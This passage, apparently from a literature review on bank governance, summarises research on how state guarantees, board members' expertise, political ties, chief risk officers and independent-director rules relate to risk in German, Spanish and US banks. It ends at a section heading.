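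The timing of their risk-taking suggests that the guarantees mattered. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (2014) compares the Landesbanken with other banks before and after the 2001 announcement. The Landesbanken began lending to riskier borrowers, and the shift was largest at the banks expected to lose most from the end of the guarantees. They also took on much more off-balance-sheet exposure to short-term debt backed by pools of loans. The announcement immediately reduced the value of staying in business, while the banks' own lenders had little reason to become stricter until the guarantees ended. Political ownership predated 2001, so it cannot by itself explain why risk rose then.

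Hau and Thum reply that the guarantees did not lead the state-owned banks to borrow too much, because those banks had less debt relative to their equity than the private banks in 2006 and 2007. That comparison leaves out the off-balance-sheet vehicles through which several Landesbanken had taken their risks.

The guarantees do not explain everything either. All the Landesbanken lost them on the same day, but, as König and Wruuck (2011) note, some made heavy losses in the crisis and others only small ones. Sachsen LB lost 2.9% of its assets, while Helaba, the Landesbank for Hesse and Thuringia, lost 0.3%. The German evidence makes it plausible that competence affected how each bank responded to the same pressure, but it cannot separate a board's inexperience from everything else that distinguished a state-owned bank.

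### Local savings banks under the same guarantees

Towns and counties own the Sparkassen, and local politicians sit on their boards. The Sparkassen had the same guarantees as the Landesbanken and lost them at the same time, but the law confines each one to its home region. They typically do no international business, so it matters less if their boards know nothing about American mortgage securities. As part-owners of the Landesbanken, the Sparkassen were still exposed to those banks' losses.

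Researchers disagree about how the Sparkassen responded to the end of the guarantees. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-taking* finds that the Sparkassen cut off their riskiest borrowers, while German banks that had never had the guarantee did not. It also finds that the Sparkassen relied less on the kinds of debt whose price depends most on a bank's safety. *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* concludes that the Sparkassen took more risk, because higher borrowing costs spread to them from the Landesbanken and made their business less valuable.

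If the Sparkassen did become more cautious, then banks with political boards can lend more safely, at least where the law limits what they can do. Hau and Thum excluded the Sparkassen from their sample because of these limits, so their study cannot show whether the local boards were more competent than those of the Landesbanken.

### German boards fifteen years later

Since 2009, German law has required a bank's supervisory board to have the knowledge and experience to oversee its managers. The financial regulator, BaFin, began by checking more than 3,000 résumés, according to INSEAD Knowledge. BaFin planned to send weak members on executive courses and to consider sanctions only if they refused. The law did not apply to people appointed before September 2009.

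In 2023, Hau, Radach and Thum repeated the survey of board members using the same 14 indicators (*Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, 2024). Of the original 29 banks, five had closed and seven had merged with others in the sample. That left 17 banks, nine private and eight public.

Most of the surviving banks scored slightly higher in education, financial experience and management experience in 2023 than in 2008. Public banks still scored much lower than private ones in finance and management, and the banks whose boards had the most financial experience in 2008 generally still had the most in 2023. BaFin had rejected very few candidates since 2010. Hau and colleagues conclude that the law had little practical effect and recommend that supervisors measure and publish board competence.

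The update does not test whether the 2023 scores predict losses. Hau and colleagues rely for that link on the original study and a table of later studies from other countries, most of which associate competence with better performance. Many of those studies measure profits rather than risk, and the table omits Minton and colleagues' contrary result for US banks. Hau and colleagues also argue that competence probably causes good performance, because a successful bank would have no reason to pay for expert directors who contributed nothing. But the association may instead arise because experts prefer to join the boards of well-run banks.

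### The cajas and the people who ran them

Spain's cajas began in the nineteenth century as small savings institutions for the poor. They gave part of their profits to social and cultural projects and kept the rest as reserves. Nobody held shares in a caja, so a bank could not take one over, although a caja could buy a bank. A caja also could not raise much money from outside investors, because the only share-like securities it could issue carried no votes.

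A general assembly took the place of the shareholders' meeting and elected the board. A 1985 law gave depositors 44% of the votes in the assembly, local governments 40%, founders 11% and employees 5%, according to *Antes del diluvio* (Santos, 2014). Regional governments soon changed these shares through their own laws. In 1997 the region of Valencia gave 28% of the seats to the regional government and another 28% to municipalities. A national law of 2002 limited public authorities to half the votes, but politicians could also take seats meant for other groups.

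Politicians had reason to want control of a caja because it could finance building projects that brought jobs and growth before the next election. Santos describes how the Caja del Mediterráneo invested in projects that the Valencian government sponsored, including the Terra Mítica amusement park. At Caja Madrid, the conservative party and a trade union agreed in 1996 to replace the chairman, an economist, with a lawyer. Their agreement called for renewed relations with property developers and blocked changes that would have made it easier to raise capital.

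The cajas' managers were also hard to remove for poor performance. Salas (2021) cites earlier research which found that poor results led independent commercial banks, but not cajas, to replace their chief executives.

### The chairman's background and the loan book

Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, found that loans to the property industry made up between 13% and 44% of lending in 2007 at the 30 cajas with suitable data. Cajas with a larger share of these loans generally had a larger share of bad loans in July 2009, when bad loans ranged from under 2% to over 7% of lending.

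Cuñat and Garicano first examined the rules for appointing the board. The share of seats reserved for local and regional governments did not predict property lending or bad loans. The founders' share was also unrelated to property lending, but a share 11 percentage points higher was associated with about half a percentage point fewer bad loans. (The paper's text gives 4.9%, which does not match its own estimate.)

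Official seat shares don't reliably show who was on a board, since politicians often sat as representatives of depositors or employees. The researchers therefore searched public records for board members who belonged to a party or had held political appointments. Cajas with more politicians on their boards had lent less to the property industry. This result is largely due to three Basque cajas, which had some of the most political boards in Spain and also had conservative loan books, perhaps because the Basque economy was different.

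After accounting for the Basque cajas, a savings bank with ten percentage points more politicians on its board had a bad-loan rate about 0.2 percentage points higher. This difference is small compared with the average rate of about 4%, and the evidence for it is not strong. The researchers conclude that board composition had little clear effect.

The chairman's background mattered more. Chairmen of cajas usually had executive power. Because several might have shaped the same loan book, Cuñat and Garicano averaged the characteristics of everyone who had held the post since 2001. Postgraduate education was associated with a bad-loan share about 1.0 percentage point lower and banking experience with one 1.2 points lower, while having held public office was associated with one 0.8 points higher. By these estimates, a caja chaired by a former politician with neither qualification would have a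 bad-loan share about 3 points higher than one whose chairman had both and no political past. Cajas whose chairmen had a postgraduate degree or banking experience had also put roughly 6 percentage points less of their lending into property.

The last three chairmen of CajaSur, a savings bank in Andalusia, were Catholic priests trained in theology, and 7.8% of its loans were bad in 2009. At Unicaja, another Andalusian savings bank, the chairman had a doctorate in economics and 2.9% of loans were bad. But Unicaja's chairman had also held a senior post in the regional government, so the comparison is better evidence about training than about keeping politicians out.

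If property lending was a reasonable gamble that later went wrong, the cajas that did badly in the crisis should have earned more during the boom. Cajas with educated or experienced chairmen did better in the crisis but also earned higher returns in 2006, which suggests that these chairmen were better at the job. Cajas chaired by former politicians also earned higher returns that year, so a gamble could explain their later losses. But they had not lent noticeably more to the property industry, so it is unclear what the gamble would have been.

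### How far the chairman explains the losses

Cuñat and Garicano acknowledge they cannot prove the chairmen caused the difference. The people who controlled a caja chose its chairman, and those who wanted easy loans for builders may have looked for someone who would not object. Politics would then matter through the appointment, even if the number of politicians on the board did not show it.

The study also leaves out the bad loans of Caja Castilla-La Mancha, which the Bank of Spain took over in 2009. Its reported share of bad loans rose by more than 8 percentage points during the takeover, to 17.3%, which Cuñat and Garicano attribute to the central bank's stricter accounting. Excluding the figure keeps one extreme case from dominating the results, but it also removes a major failure from the evidence. With it included, cajas that gave politicians seats meant for other groups had significantly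 more bad loans. The jump also raises the possibility that other cajas were still hiding losses, which would make the 2009 figures an unreliable measure of how badly each had lent.

*Governance, human capital and politicisation of Spanish banks* (García-Cestona and Sagarra, 2022) compared 42 cajas with 16 commercial banks between 2004 and 2009. At the cajas, 7.5% of chairmen had previously worked at another bank, compared with 40% at the commercial banks. Cuñat and Garicano had found that about half of the cajas' chairmen had banking experience, so the two studies almost certainly define banking experience differently. About 48% of the cajas' chairmen had been political appointees, compared with 15% at the commercial banks.

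García-Cestona and Sagarra found weaker evidence that outside banking experience protects a bank. A chairman's years at other banks predicted lower risk on only one of their four measures, while years at the same bank did so on three, though the effect on bad loans was small. The share of bad loans rose about 0.8 percentage points less during the crisis at banks whose chairman had a doctorate in business economics or a prestigious MBA, but these chairmen took somewhat more risk over the whole period on two other measures. A chairman's political past had no clear effect on risk.

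The share of seats that politicians held didn't either, even after the researchers reclassified politicians who sat for other groups. Cajas with more seats for employees or depositors had higher returns and less volatile earnings in the crisis. An additional ten percentage points of seats for depositors was associated with a return on assets about 0.15 percentage points higher. Employees and depositors could lose their jobs or savings if a caja fails, so they may press for caution. But their seats made no difference to the share of bad loans. García-Cestona and Sagarra also describe their results as associations rather than effects.

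Salas cites a study by Pablo de Andrés and colleagues in which cajas with more financial expertise on the board as a whole were more solvent.

### How the boom hid the problem

Before the crisis, commercial banks looked riskier than cajas on two of García-Cestona and Sagarra's four measures. Once the crisis began, commercial banks did better on all four, and their share of bad loans rose by about 1.1 percentage points less. The two measures that had favoured the cajas were based on how stable a bank's earnings were. A lender with too many loans to builders can have very stable earnings during a property boom, because almost everyone repays.

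House prices in Spain roughly tripled between early 1997 and early 2008. A builder in trouble could sell at a profit, so few loans went bad while the cajas were making their worst ones. Santos argues that people who understood the cajas' weaknesses struggled to make a case for reform when profits were high. Jaime Terceiro had published a warning about the cajas' governance in 1995, the year before he lost his post as chairman of Caja Madrid.

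The cajas also had a good record. Juan Ramón Quintás Seoane writes in *Cajas de Ahorros españolas* that they had never needed public money in nearly two centuries before the crisis. Santos's history supports part of this defence. Between 1978 and 1983, 51 of Spain's 110 banks had solvency problems, while the cajas largely escaped because conservative management and tighter rules had kept their balance sheets healthy.

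Those rules changed in 1977, when the government allowed cajas to do the same business as banks, and in 1988, when it let them open branches anywhere in Spain. The number of caja branches roughly doubled between 1985 and 2008, to almost 25,000. Research by Manuel Illueca and colleagues, which García-Cestona and Sagarra cite, links this expansion and the cajas' political control to riskier lending and more defaults. Commercial banks also lent heavily to the property industry, and Santos suggests that they may have taken the best borrowers and left the worst to the cajas.

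Spain had 45 cajas in 2007, of which 12 remained at the end of 2012, and only the two smallest had stayed out of the restructuring. The authorities at first encouraged strong cajas to merge with weak ones. A 2010 reform then led cajas to transfer their banking business to companies with shares, which could raise capital and be bought by other banks. Caja Madrid and Valencia's Bancaja became part of Bankia, which the government nationalized in 2012.

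The reform also reduced the limit on public authorities' votes from 50% to 40% and set standards of experience and education for those in charge, but the standards came too late to help most cajas. Cuñat and Garicano presented their findings to the Bank of Spain during the reform process, according to *Addressing a significant 'hidden' factor behind Spain's failed banks* (Vasile, 2017).

### Banks without shareholders or a clear mandate

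The people running a bank can have reasons to gamble even when it has no shareholders. Unlike the manager of a mutual thrift, the head of a caja could gain status and income from expansion, and the politicians on its board could benefit from what it built.

Vague mandates made it harder to hold anyone to account. García-Cestona and Sagarra list five goals for the cajas, including regional development, wider access to banking and profit. A chairman could defend almost any loan by citing one of these goals. The Landesbanken also had a public purpose, which gave them no obvious reason to invest in American mortgages, and a board of politicians was poorly equipped to judge whether the managers should do so.

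Financial expertise on the board would probably have helped these banks, even though US banks with more expert boards took more risk before 2008. The German and Spanish banks had no private shareholders to serve, so a director who understood finance would have been more likely to expose a bad investment than to favour risks at creditors' expense. This explanation does not fit Germany's cooperative banks well, because those with more expert boards also took more risk.

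The limits on what a bank could do may have mattered as much as the people on its board, and those limits did not depend on directors who understood complex finance. The cajas came through the banking crisis of the late 1970s and early 1980s in good health after decades of tight rules, and the Sparkassen could not follow the Landesbanken into foreign markets.

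## Chief risk officers and risk committees in US banks

Bank directors meet only a few times a year and depend on the bank's staff to measure and report its risks. Those staff usually work for a chief risk officer, the executive who oversees risk across the company. The directors' independence and expertise may matter little if traders can ignore that officer, or if bad news reaches the chief executive but not the board. Ellul and Yerramilli mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to warn senior managers about subprime loans but could not restrain them.

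A risk officer's main opponents are the bank's own traders and executives. They earn bonuses on profits that may come from accepting a small chance of a very large loss, and outsiders struggle to tell these profits from those earned through skill. The risk officer is better placed to tell the difference, but needs enough authority to make a trader cut a profitable position.

### An index of risk officers' standing

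Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from among the 100 largest in the United States. At the end of 2007 they held 78% of the banking system's assets. The researchers used the companies' public filings to record six features for each year from 1994 to 2009:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
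- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether the board committee that oversaw risk had at least one independent director with experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies

They combined the six features using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the banks differ. Features that tend to occur together get the most weight. They recalculated the weights each year so a bank's score never depended on later information.

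The share of large banks with a risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 96% in 2006, but few of these officers ranked with the most senior executives. In 2006, the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at 30% of the banks. The share of banks where the risk officer was an executive officer fell from 63% in 2005 to 57% in 2006 and 49% in 2007. Counting the banks with risk officers would not have revealed this decline, though it would have revealed the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, where the post was vacant for much of 2022.

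### Tail risk and bad loans in the crisis

Banks with higher average scores for 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, after adjusting for size, capital, profitability, funding and earlier bad loans. A one-standard-deviation higher score was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk.

Wells Fargo had the highest score, 1.27, while Citigroup, which needed several rounds of government help, scored 0.48. According to the estimates, a bank with Wells Fargo's score would have lost about 2.3 percentage points less, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days than an otherwise identical bank with Citigroup's score. Its bad loans would also have been lower, by an amount equal to about 1.5% of its assets. The lowest score, 0.14, belonged to Corus Bankshares, a lender to condominium developers that failed in 2009. But Wachovia came close to collapse in 2008 despite an above-average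 score of 0.83.

The evidence is less clear on what the banks with strong risk officers did differently. In a 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that these banks held fewer mortgage securities without government backing and traded fewer derivatives. In the final version, neither difference is statistically significant once they account for the very large holdings of the biggest banks.

The relation with tail risk also appears over the longer period from 1995 to 2010. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower. This estimate compares each bank with itself at other times, so lasting differences between banks cannot explain it. However, the *Internet Appendix for "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk"* (2012) also uses the same index weights every year, and the estimate then falls by half and is no longer statistically significant.

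The lower risk does not seem to have reduced shareholders' returns. Banks with higher scores had better share returns during the crisis and no worse returns in other years. This suggests that strong risk officers mostly prevented risks that benefited traders and executives more than shareholders. The results are weak evidence on whether a risk officer could stop a bank from taking risks that its shareholders wanted.

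### The risk officer's pay and the board's oversight

A risk manager's pay is a plausible sign of power, because a trader is less likely to defer to someone who ranks far below the other executives. Ellul and Yerramilli cite research by Benjamin Keys and colleagues, who found that mortgages were less likely to default when the lender's risk manager received a larger share of the total pay of its top five executives.

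Ellul and Yerramilli also replaced the index with two separate measures, the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight of risk. During the crisis, banks with better oversight had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk, although the tail risk result was significant only at the 10% level. Relative pay clearly predicted only a higher return on assets. Over the longer period, higher relative pay was weakly related to lower tail risk, and board oversight was unrelated to it. Neither measure mattered when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time.

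The pay measure may be too crude to detect an effect. Companies must disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so the researchers could not observe the risk officer's pay at about 70% of the banks in 2006. They assumed it was just below that of the fifth-best-paid executive, so the measure does not distinguish a risk officer who narrowly missed the top five from one far down the hierarchy.

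The oversight measure combines the two committee features in the index, having a director with finance experience and meeting frequently. It was associated with lower risk, although banks with more financial experts on the board as a whole took more risk before 2008. This might be because an expert on the risk committee has a specific duty to examine the bank's risks. Banks with more independent boards had somewhat higher index scores, but a bank's score did not clearly rise when its own board became more independent.

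### Did cautious banks simply choose stronger risk officers?

Selection is a problem here as well, because a cautious bank may both take few risks and give its risk officer a high rank. A bank that plans to take large risks may also give its risk officer a high rank, because it needs stronger controls, and that would make risk officers look less effective than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli used the 1998 Russian financial crisis to test whether banks tend to choose controls that suit their risks. If so, banks should have strengthened their controls after heavy losses. But banks with high tail risk in 1998 did not strengthen their controls more than other banks did, and their controls scored lower in the following years. The researchers conclude that a bank's business model or culture tends to shape both its risks and its controls, which supports the objection to their main result.

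The researchers tried to address this problem with an instrumental variable. Scores rose at many banks between 1998 and 2000, and they used the average rise at other banks of similar size to predict each bank's later score. One bank's culture should not affect how its peers reorganized. The instrument predicts scores reasonably well, and banks with higher predicted scores had lower tail risk, both in the crisis and from 2001 to 2010. These results are significant only at the 10% level.

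The instrument also has a weakness. A 1999 law had just removed some restrictions on what banks could do, and banks of similar size may have changed their businesses in similar ways in response. Those changes could have directly affected their later risk. Ellul and Yerramilli say only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot entirely explain their findings. Strong risk officers probably helped, but the evidence does not show how much.

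### Who hears from the risk officer

A risk officer who reports only to the chief executive depends on the person whose plans he or she may need to oppose. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined who the chief risk officer reported to in 2006 at 85 of the larger US banks. The officer reported directly to the board at seven banks and to the chief executive at six. The rest had some other arrangement or no chief risk officer.

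From July 2007 to December 2008 the 85 banks' shares lost 26% on average. After adjusting for size, capital, lending and governance, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at the seven banks where the risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at the six where the officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither reporting line. Return on equity showed the same pattern. Whether the risk officer sat on the executive board made no clear difference, either among these banks or in a larger sample of 372.

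The 52-point gap is very large, but it comes from only 13 banks, so one or two unusual cases could account for much of it. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid instrument, so the seven banks may simply have been more careful. The study also measures shareholder returns rather than risk.

The results for committees are similar to Ellul and Yerramilli's. Banks with a separate risk committee had lower returns, but returns were about 5 points higher for each additional meeting the committee held in 2006. By these estimates, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year to offset the lower returns associated with having one, and the average was about four.

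### When a required committee reduces risk

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018. Most of the banks covered by the original rule already had a risk committee when the act passed.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* that there was no good reason to expect the requirement to make banks safer. Their theory assumes that a board wants the amount of risk that maximizes shareholders' wealth within regulatory limits.

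To find that amount, the board needs reliable measures of risk. These are harder to check than ordinary accounts because they are mostly forecasts, such as how much a portfolio's value might swing. At a bank that mainly makes simple loans, the full board can judge risk from the usual financial reports. At a large bank with complex trading, checking the measures takes so much time and specialist knowledge that a committee is worthwhile. But its members may form a clique or keep information from other directors, who may become less attentive to risk.

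A committee that works well therefore moves the bank closer to the amount of risk that suits shareholders, which may be higher or lower than before. Stulz and colleagues identify two situations in which it should reduce risk:

1. Managers are taking more risk than shareholders want, and the committee helps the board to stop them.
2. Shareholders want more risk than regulators do, and the regulators persuade the committee to take their side.

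In the second case the committee reduces risk only by serving someone other than the shareholders, so its effect depends on its mandate.

Stulz and colleagues tested the theory on banks large enough to fall under the Dodd-Frank rule. Banks that had a risk committee in 2006 were no safer in the financial crisis, and performed no better, than banks without one. Risk also did not fall, on average, at banks that added a committee between 2003 and 2018. Committees could still have reduced risk at some banks and raised it at others, as the theory allows. But the results are evidence against the idea that banks without a committee generally take too much risk and that creating one corrects this.

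The researchers also interviewed 20 chairs of risk committees at financial institutions. Regulatory matters took up much of the committees' time, and many of the chairs dealt directly with bank supervisors. This gives regulators a way to influence the board without going through the chief executive, as in the second situation. The chairs reported no serious tension with chief executives as a result, though they may have been reluctant to admit any.

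*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* points out that banks might comply with the Dodd-Frank rules on committees and risk officers but treat them as a nuisance. That possibility fits the evidence that experience and frequent meetings matter more than whether a committee exists.

### Risk limits and the managers who override them

A board can also approve a risk appetite statement, which sets out how much risk the bank will accept, usually with numerical limits. Gontarek and Belghitar (2018), in *Risk governance*, studied US bank holding companies that adopted such practices after regulators intervened. They found that the practices were strongly associated with tail risk and that the banks that adopted them performed better. Since regulators were also demanding more capital and stricter stress tests in those years, the limits may explain only part of these results.

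Risk limits do little if managers can raise or ignore them. Lehman Brothers had a respected chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, who resisted its rapid expansion into commercial property and loans for company takeovers. In 2007 the bank moved her to a job dealing with regulators and gave her post to its former chief financial officer. Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that managers had repeatedly exceeded or raised the bank's risk limits and left some of its riskiest investments out of its stress tests. He did not think these decisions would support a legal claim against the managers or directors, because the limits were internal rules that the bank was free to change.

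Lehman's score on the index of risk officers' standing might not have fallen when the bank replaced Antoncic, because it still had a chief risk officer. But higher scores still predicted lower tail risk in the crisis when Ellul and Yerramilli added Lehman and nine other investment banks and financial firms to their sample.

Risk management was weak for longer at HBOS, a British bank that needed a public rescue in 2008. In 2004 the bank dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, after he warned that its controls were not keeping up with its sales culture. HBOS denied dismissing him for the warnings, and an inquiry it commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG supported the bank. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that the central risk department had little standing compared with the lending divisions. Its successive directors had lacked experience in managing risk and knew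 that their next promotion would probably come from elsewhere in the bank. Keeping Moore might not have saved HBOS, because his warnings mostly concerned sales to retail customers, while the largest losses came from lending to companies. Giving the risk department more authority over corporate lending would have had a better chance of saving the bank.

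## Companies required by law to add independent directors

A bank decides how much authority its risk officer has and, within legal limits, who its directors are. The reasons for those choices may also affect its risks, and statistical adjustments only partly solve this problem. Better evidence comes from changes that companies did not choose, such as a law requiring more independent directors or an independent director's sudden death. Studies of such changes suggest that independent directors can matter to shareholders, but few of these studies measure risk, and even fewer concern banks.

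### How companies come to have the boards they have

*Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) describes a board's independence as the outcome of bargaining between the directors and the chief executive. In Hermalin and Weisbach's 1998 model, the company's results give directors a first indication of the chief executive's ability. The directors can then make the effort to learn more, and a more independent board is more likely to do so. Chief executives prefer to avoid that scrutiny. One who has done exceptionally well is hard to replace and can use this bargaining power to get a less independent board. After poor results, the directors have more bargaining power and more outsiders join the board.

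Hermalin and Weisbach survey other research that supports both predictions. Companies tend to add independent directors after performing badly, and boards become less independent the longer a chief executive stays. A researcher who compares companies at a single date may therefore find the most independent boards at companies that were already performing badly.

The distinction matters for regulation. For example, companies with smaller boards tend to be more profitable. If many companies have too many directors, a legal limit on board size would help them. But if something else, such as the chief executive's earlier performance, determines both board size and profits, a limit would be "at best useless and possibly counterproductive".

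Simply comparing companies can make independent directors appear to increase risk when they actually reduce it. Suppose that every ten percentage points of independent directors on a board lower a company's chance of default over five years by 0.5 percentage points. Mining companies would have a 12% chance of default with no independent directors, but nervous investors have pressed them to fill 80% of their board seats with independent directors, which lowers the chance to 8%. Food companies would have a 6% chance with no independent directors, and their boards are 40% independent, which lowers it to 4%. A researcher who looks only at board independence and default rates would find that the companies with more independent boards are twice as likely to default.

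The slope that the researcher finds, per percentage point of independence, is the sum of two parts:

slope found = true effect + difference in underlying risk ÷ difference in independence

Here the sum is −0.05 + 6/40 = +0.10. The second term, 0.15, is three times as large as the first and has the opposite sign. Comparing mining companies only with each other would remove the second term, but companies also differ in ways that no database records, such as their managers' appetite for risk.

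Now suppose a law requires every board to have a majority of independent directors. The food companies go from 40% to 60%, and their risk falls from 4% to 3%. The mining companies already comply, so nothing changes for them. Dividing the 1-point fall in risk by the 20-point rise in independent directors gives −0.05, the true effect. This is the simplest kind of instrumental variable estimate, and the instrument is whether a company had to change its board to comply.

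A recession that adds 2 points to every company's risk would not bias the estimate, because the researcher subtracts one group's change from the other's. But if the recession adds 3 points to the mining companies' risk and only 1 point to the food companies', the estimate becomes −0.15, three times the true effect.

### The American rules of 2002 and 2003

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent, which excludes anyone who takes consulting or advisory fees from the company. In 2003, the US securities regulator approved New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq rules that also require a majority of the whole board to be independent.

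Many companies already complied, so only some had to change. The draft paper *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) covers 2,897 companies. In 2000, about 19% of them fell short of only the audit committee rule, 10% of only the independent majority rule, and 17% of both. The share of companies with an independent majority rose from roughly 76% in 2000 to 94% in 2005. Companies that had not met the audit committee rule increased their share of independent directors by about 11 percentage points more than companies that already met it.

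The two groups looked similar beforehand. Return on assets averaged 15.4% at companies that did not meet the audit committee rule and 14.9% at those that did, and average share returns were the same. But companies that still had few outside directors in 2000 had resisted a trend towards independent boards. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, point out that these companies probably had characteristics that led them to choose boards with few outsiders, and adjust for further differences between the groups.

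Sarbanes-Oxley also changed the rules on accounting oversight, financial disclosure, internal controls and corporate fraud. These changes applied to both groups, so their effects would cancel out if they were equally large in each, but they may not have been. A company with a weak audit committee might also have had weak internal controls, in which case complying with the rest of the law would have cost it more.

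Some companies also changed less than their filings suggest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes companies that met the rules partly by reclassifying directors, and notes that chief executives can limit changes they do not want. Wintoki and Xi (2019), in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, found that companies replaced insiders with outsiders who met the legal definition of independence but had social or similar ties to the people they oversaw. Studies of these rules therefore measure the effect of independence as the law defines it, and directors with no ties at all might have had a larger effect.

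### Risk-taking after Sarbanes-Oxley

Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter found in *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* that, after 2002, several measures of risk-taking fell more at publicly traded US companies than at companies in other countries that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not bind. The size of the decline was related to companies' board structure, size, and research and development spending. One would expect the link with board structure if the new directors made companies more cautious.

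The link does not prove causation, because much else happened to American companies in those years. In *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley*, a published discussion of the study, Dey (2010) praises its careful analysis but advises caution in interpreting the evidence. Comparing the United States with other countries accounts for worldwide changes in risk, but not for those that affected only the United States, such as the aftermath of its accounting scandals.

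*Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?* (Litvak, 2007) proposes a cleaner comparison using foreign companies. Some types of US listing bring a foreign company under the act, and others do not. The paper matches each listed company with a similar company from the same country that has no US listing. If risk changes by a different amount in pairs where the act covers the listed company than in pairs where it does not, neither conditions in the home country nor the US listing itself can easily explain the difference. The difference would still reflect everything in the act that applied to those companies, not only the rules on directors.

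Section 404, one of the most contested parts of the law, requires managers to assess their companies' internal controls. When regulators introduced it, they made some small companies comply and left out others. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* compares the two groups and finds that companies that had to comply did not reduce their investment or other risk-taking relative to the others. This makes internal controls a less likely cause of the decline that Bargeron and colleagues found, at least at small companies. The paper also shows that earlier studies could not separate the law's effects from those of other events at the time, so the decline could still be due to independent directors or to something unconnected with the law.

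Risk-taking in these studies includes ordinary investment. A manufacturer that cancels a new factory or research project takes less risk by this measure, but its shareholders lose whatever the project would have earned, and people outside the company may be no safer. For banks, it matters more whether independent directors reduce losses to depositors and taxpayers, and a fall in investment across American industry is little evidence of that.

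### Cheap and costly information

Outside directors are less dependent on the chief executive than insiders, but they know less about the company. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) found that adding outside directors improved performance when information about the company was easy to get and worsened it when that information was hard to get.

Their 2007 draft sets out the reasoning in a simple model. A company's value falls as the cost to outsiders of becoming informed rises, and it falls faster if outsiders control the board, because they have more to learn than insiders. Below some critical cost, outside control is better for shareholders, and above it inside control is better. If every company chose the board that suited it, a law requiring outside directors could only do harm. But a chief executive who enjoys being free of oversight will keep insiders in control at some companies where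 outsiders would do better. The law helps those companies and hurts the ones where inside control was right.

Duchin and colleagues used stock market analysts' forecasts to estimate how hard it was for outsiders to learn about a company. They assumed it was easier if many analysts followed the company, if the analysts agreed with each other, and if their earnings forecasts were accurate. On average, adding outside directors had no clear effect on performance between 2000 and 2005. But raising the share of outside directors by ten percentage points increased return on assets by 2.9 percentage points at companies that were easy to learn about and lowered it by 3.9 points at companies that were hard to learn about.

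The direction of these effects is plausible, but some of the draft's estimates are too large to take at face value. At companies where information was easy to obtain, switching from an insider to an outsider majority was estimated to add 387 percentage points to share return over the whole period. When the researchers did not use the rules as an instrument, the estimated effect on return on assets at these companies was about a sixth as large as when they did. They prefer the larger estimate because it is less affected by companies' own choices.

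The draft's calculation could also have inflated the estimates, because it includes how hard it is to get information about a company only in combination with the change in its board. The technology boom ended in 2000, and companies whose earnings were hard to forecast may have done badly over the next five years whoever sat on their boards. Since boards were becoming more independent across the market, the estimated effect of the new directors could include some of that decline.

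When companies were free to choose their directors, they seem to have considered how easily outsiders could get information about the business. In 1996, the share of independent directors was 6.9 percentage points higher at companies where this information was easy to get than at those where it was hard to get. By 2005, the gap had shrunk to 2.0 points. If outside directors do worse at companies that are hard to understand, the pressure to comply pushed some of those companies towards boards that did not suit them.

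The study measured performance by return on assets, market value and share returns, so it does not test whether outsiders made companies safer. It is still relevant to risk, because a director who cannot find out what a company is doing will have difficulty stopping it from doing something dangerous.

### Boards in earlier years

Laws that change boards are rare, so researchers often follow the same companies over time instead. This controls for lasting differences between companies, but it can introduce another error. If a company adds independent directors after a bad year and then returns to its usual results, comparing its later years with the bad year will make the directors appear responsible for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

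Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, tried to correct this error using data on 6,000 companies from 1991 to 2003. They first repeated the usual methods and found that companies with more independent boards seemed to perform worse than other companies, but that the same company seemed to perform better when its board was more independent. We would expect both results if bad years lead companies to add outsiders.

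They then controlled for each company's past performance in the comparison between companies, and the estimated effect of independence fell by more than 90%. Finally, they also used companies' earlier boards and earlier results as instruments for their current boards, and found no relation between independence and performance.

The key assumption is that a company's distant past affects its unexpected results today only through things the model includes, such as its current board. Older data are more likely to meet this condition but predict the current board less well. The standard checks on the assumption are also weak, and in Wintoki and colleagues' simulations they could miss a bias of up to about 25%. Wintoki and colleagues regard natural experiments as better evidence where they exist.

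Their result is consistent with the finding that adding outsiders under the 2002–03 rules had no clear effect on average, since gains at some companies could have offset losses at others. Wintoki and colleagues did not separate companies by how hard they were to understand, or examine whether independent boards affected risk.

### Directors who live nearby

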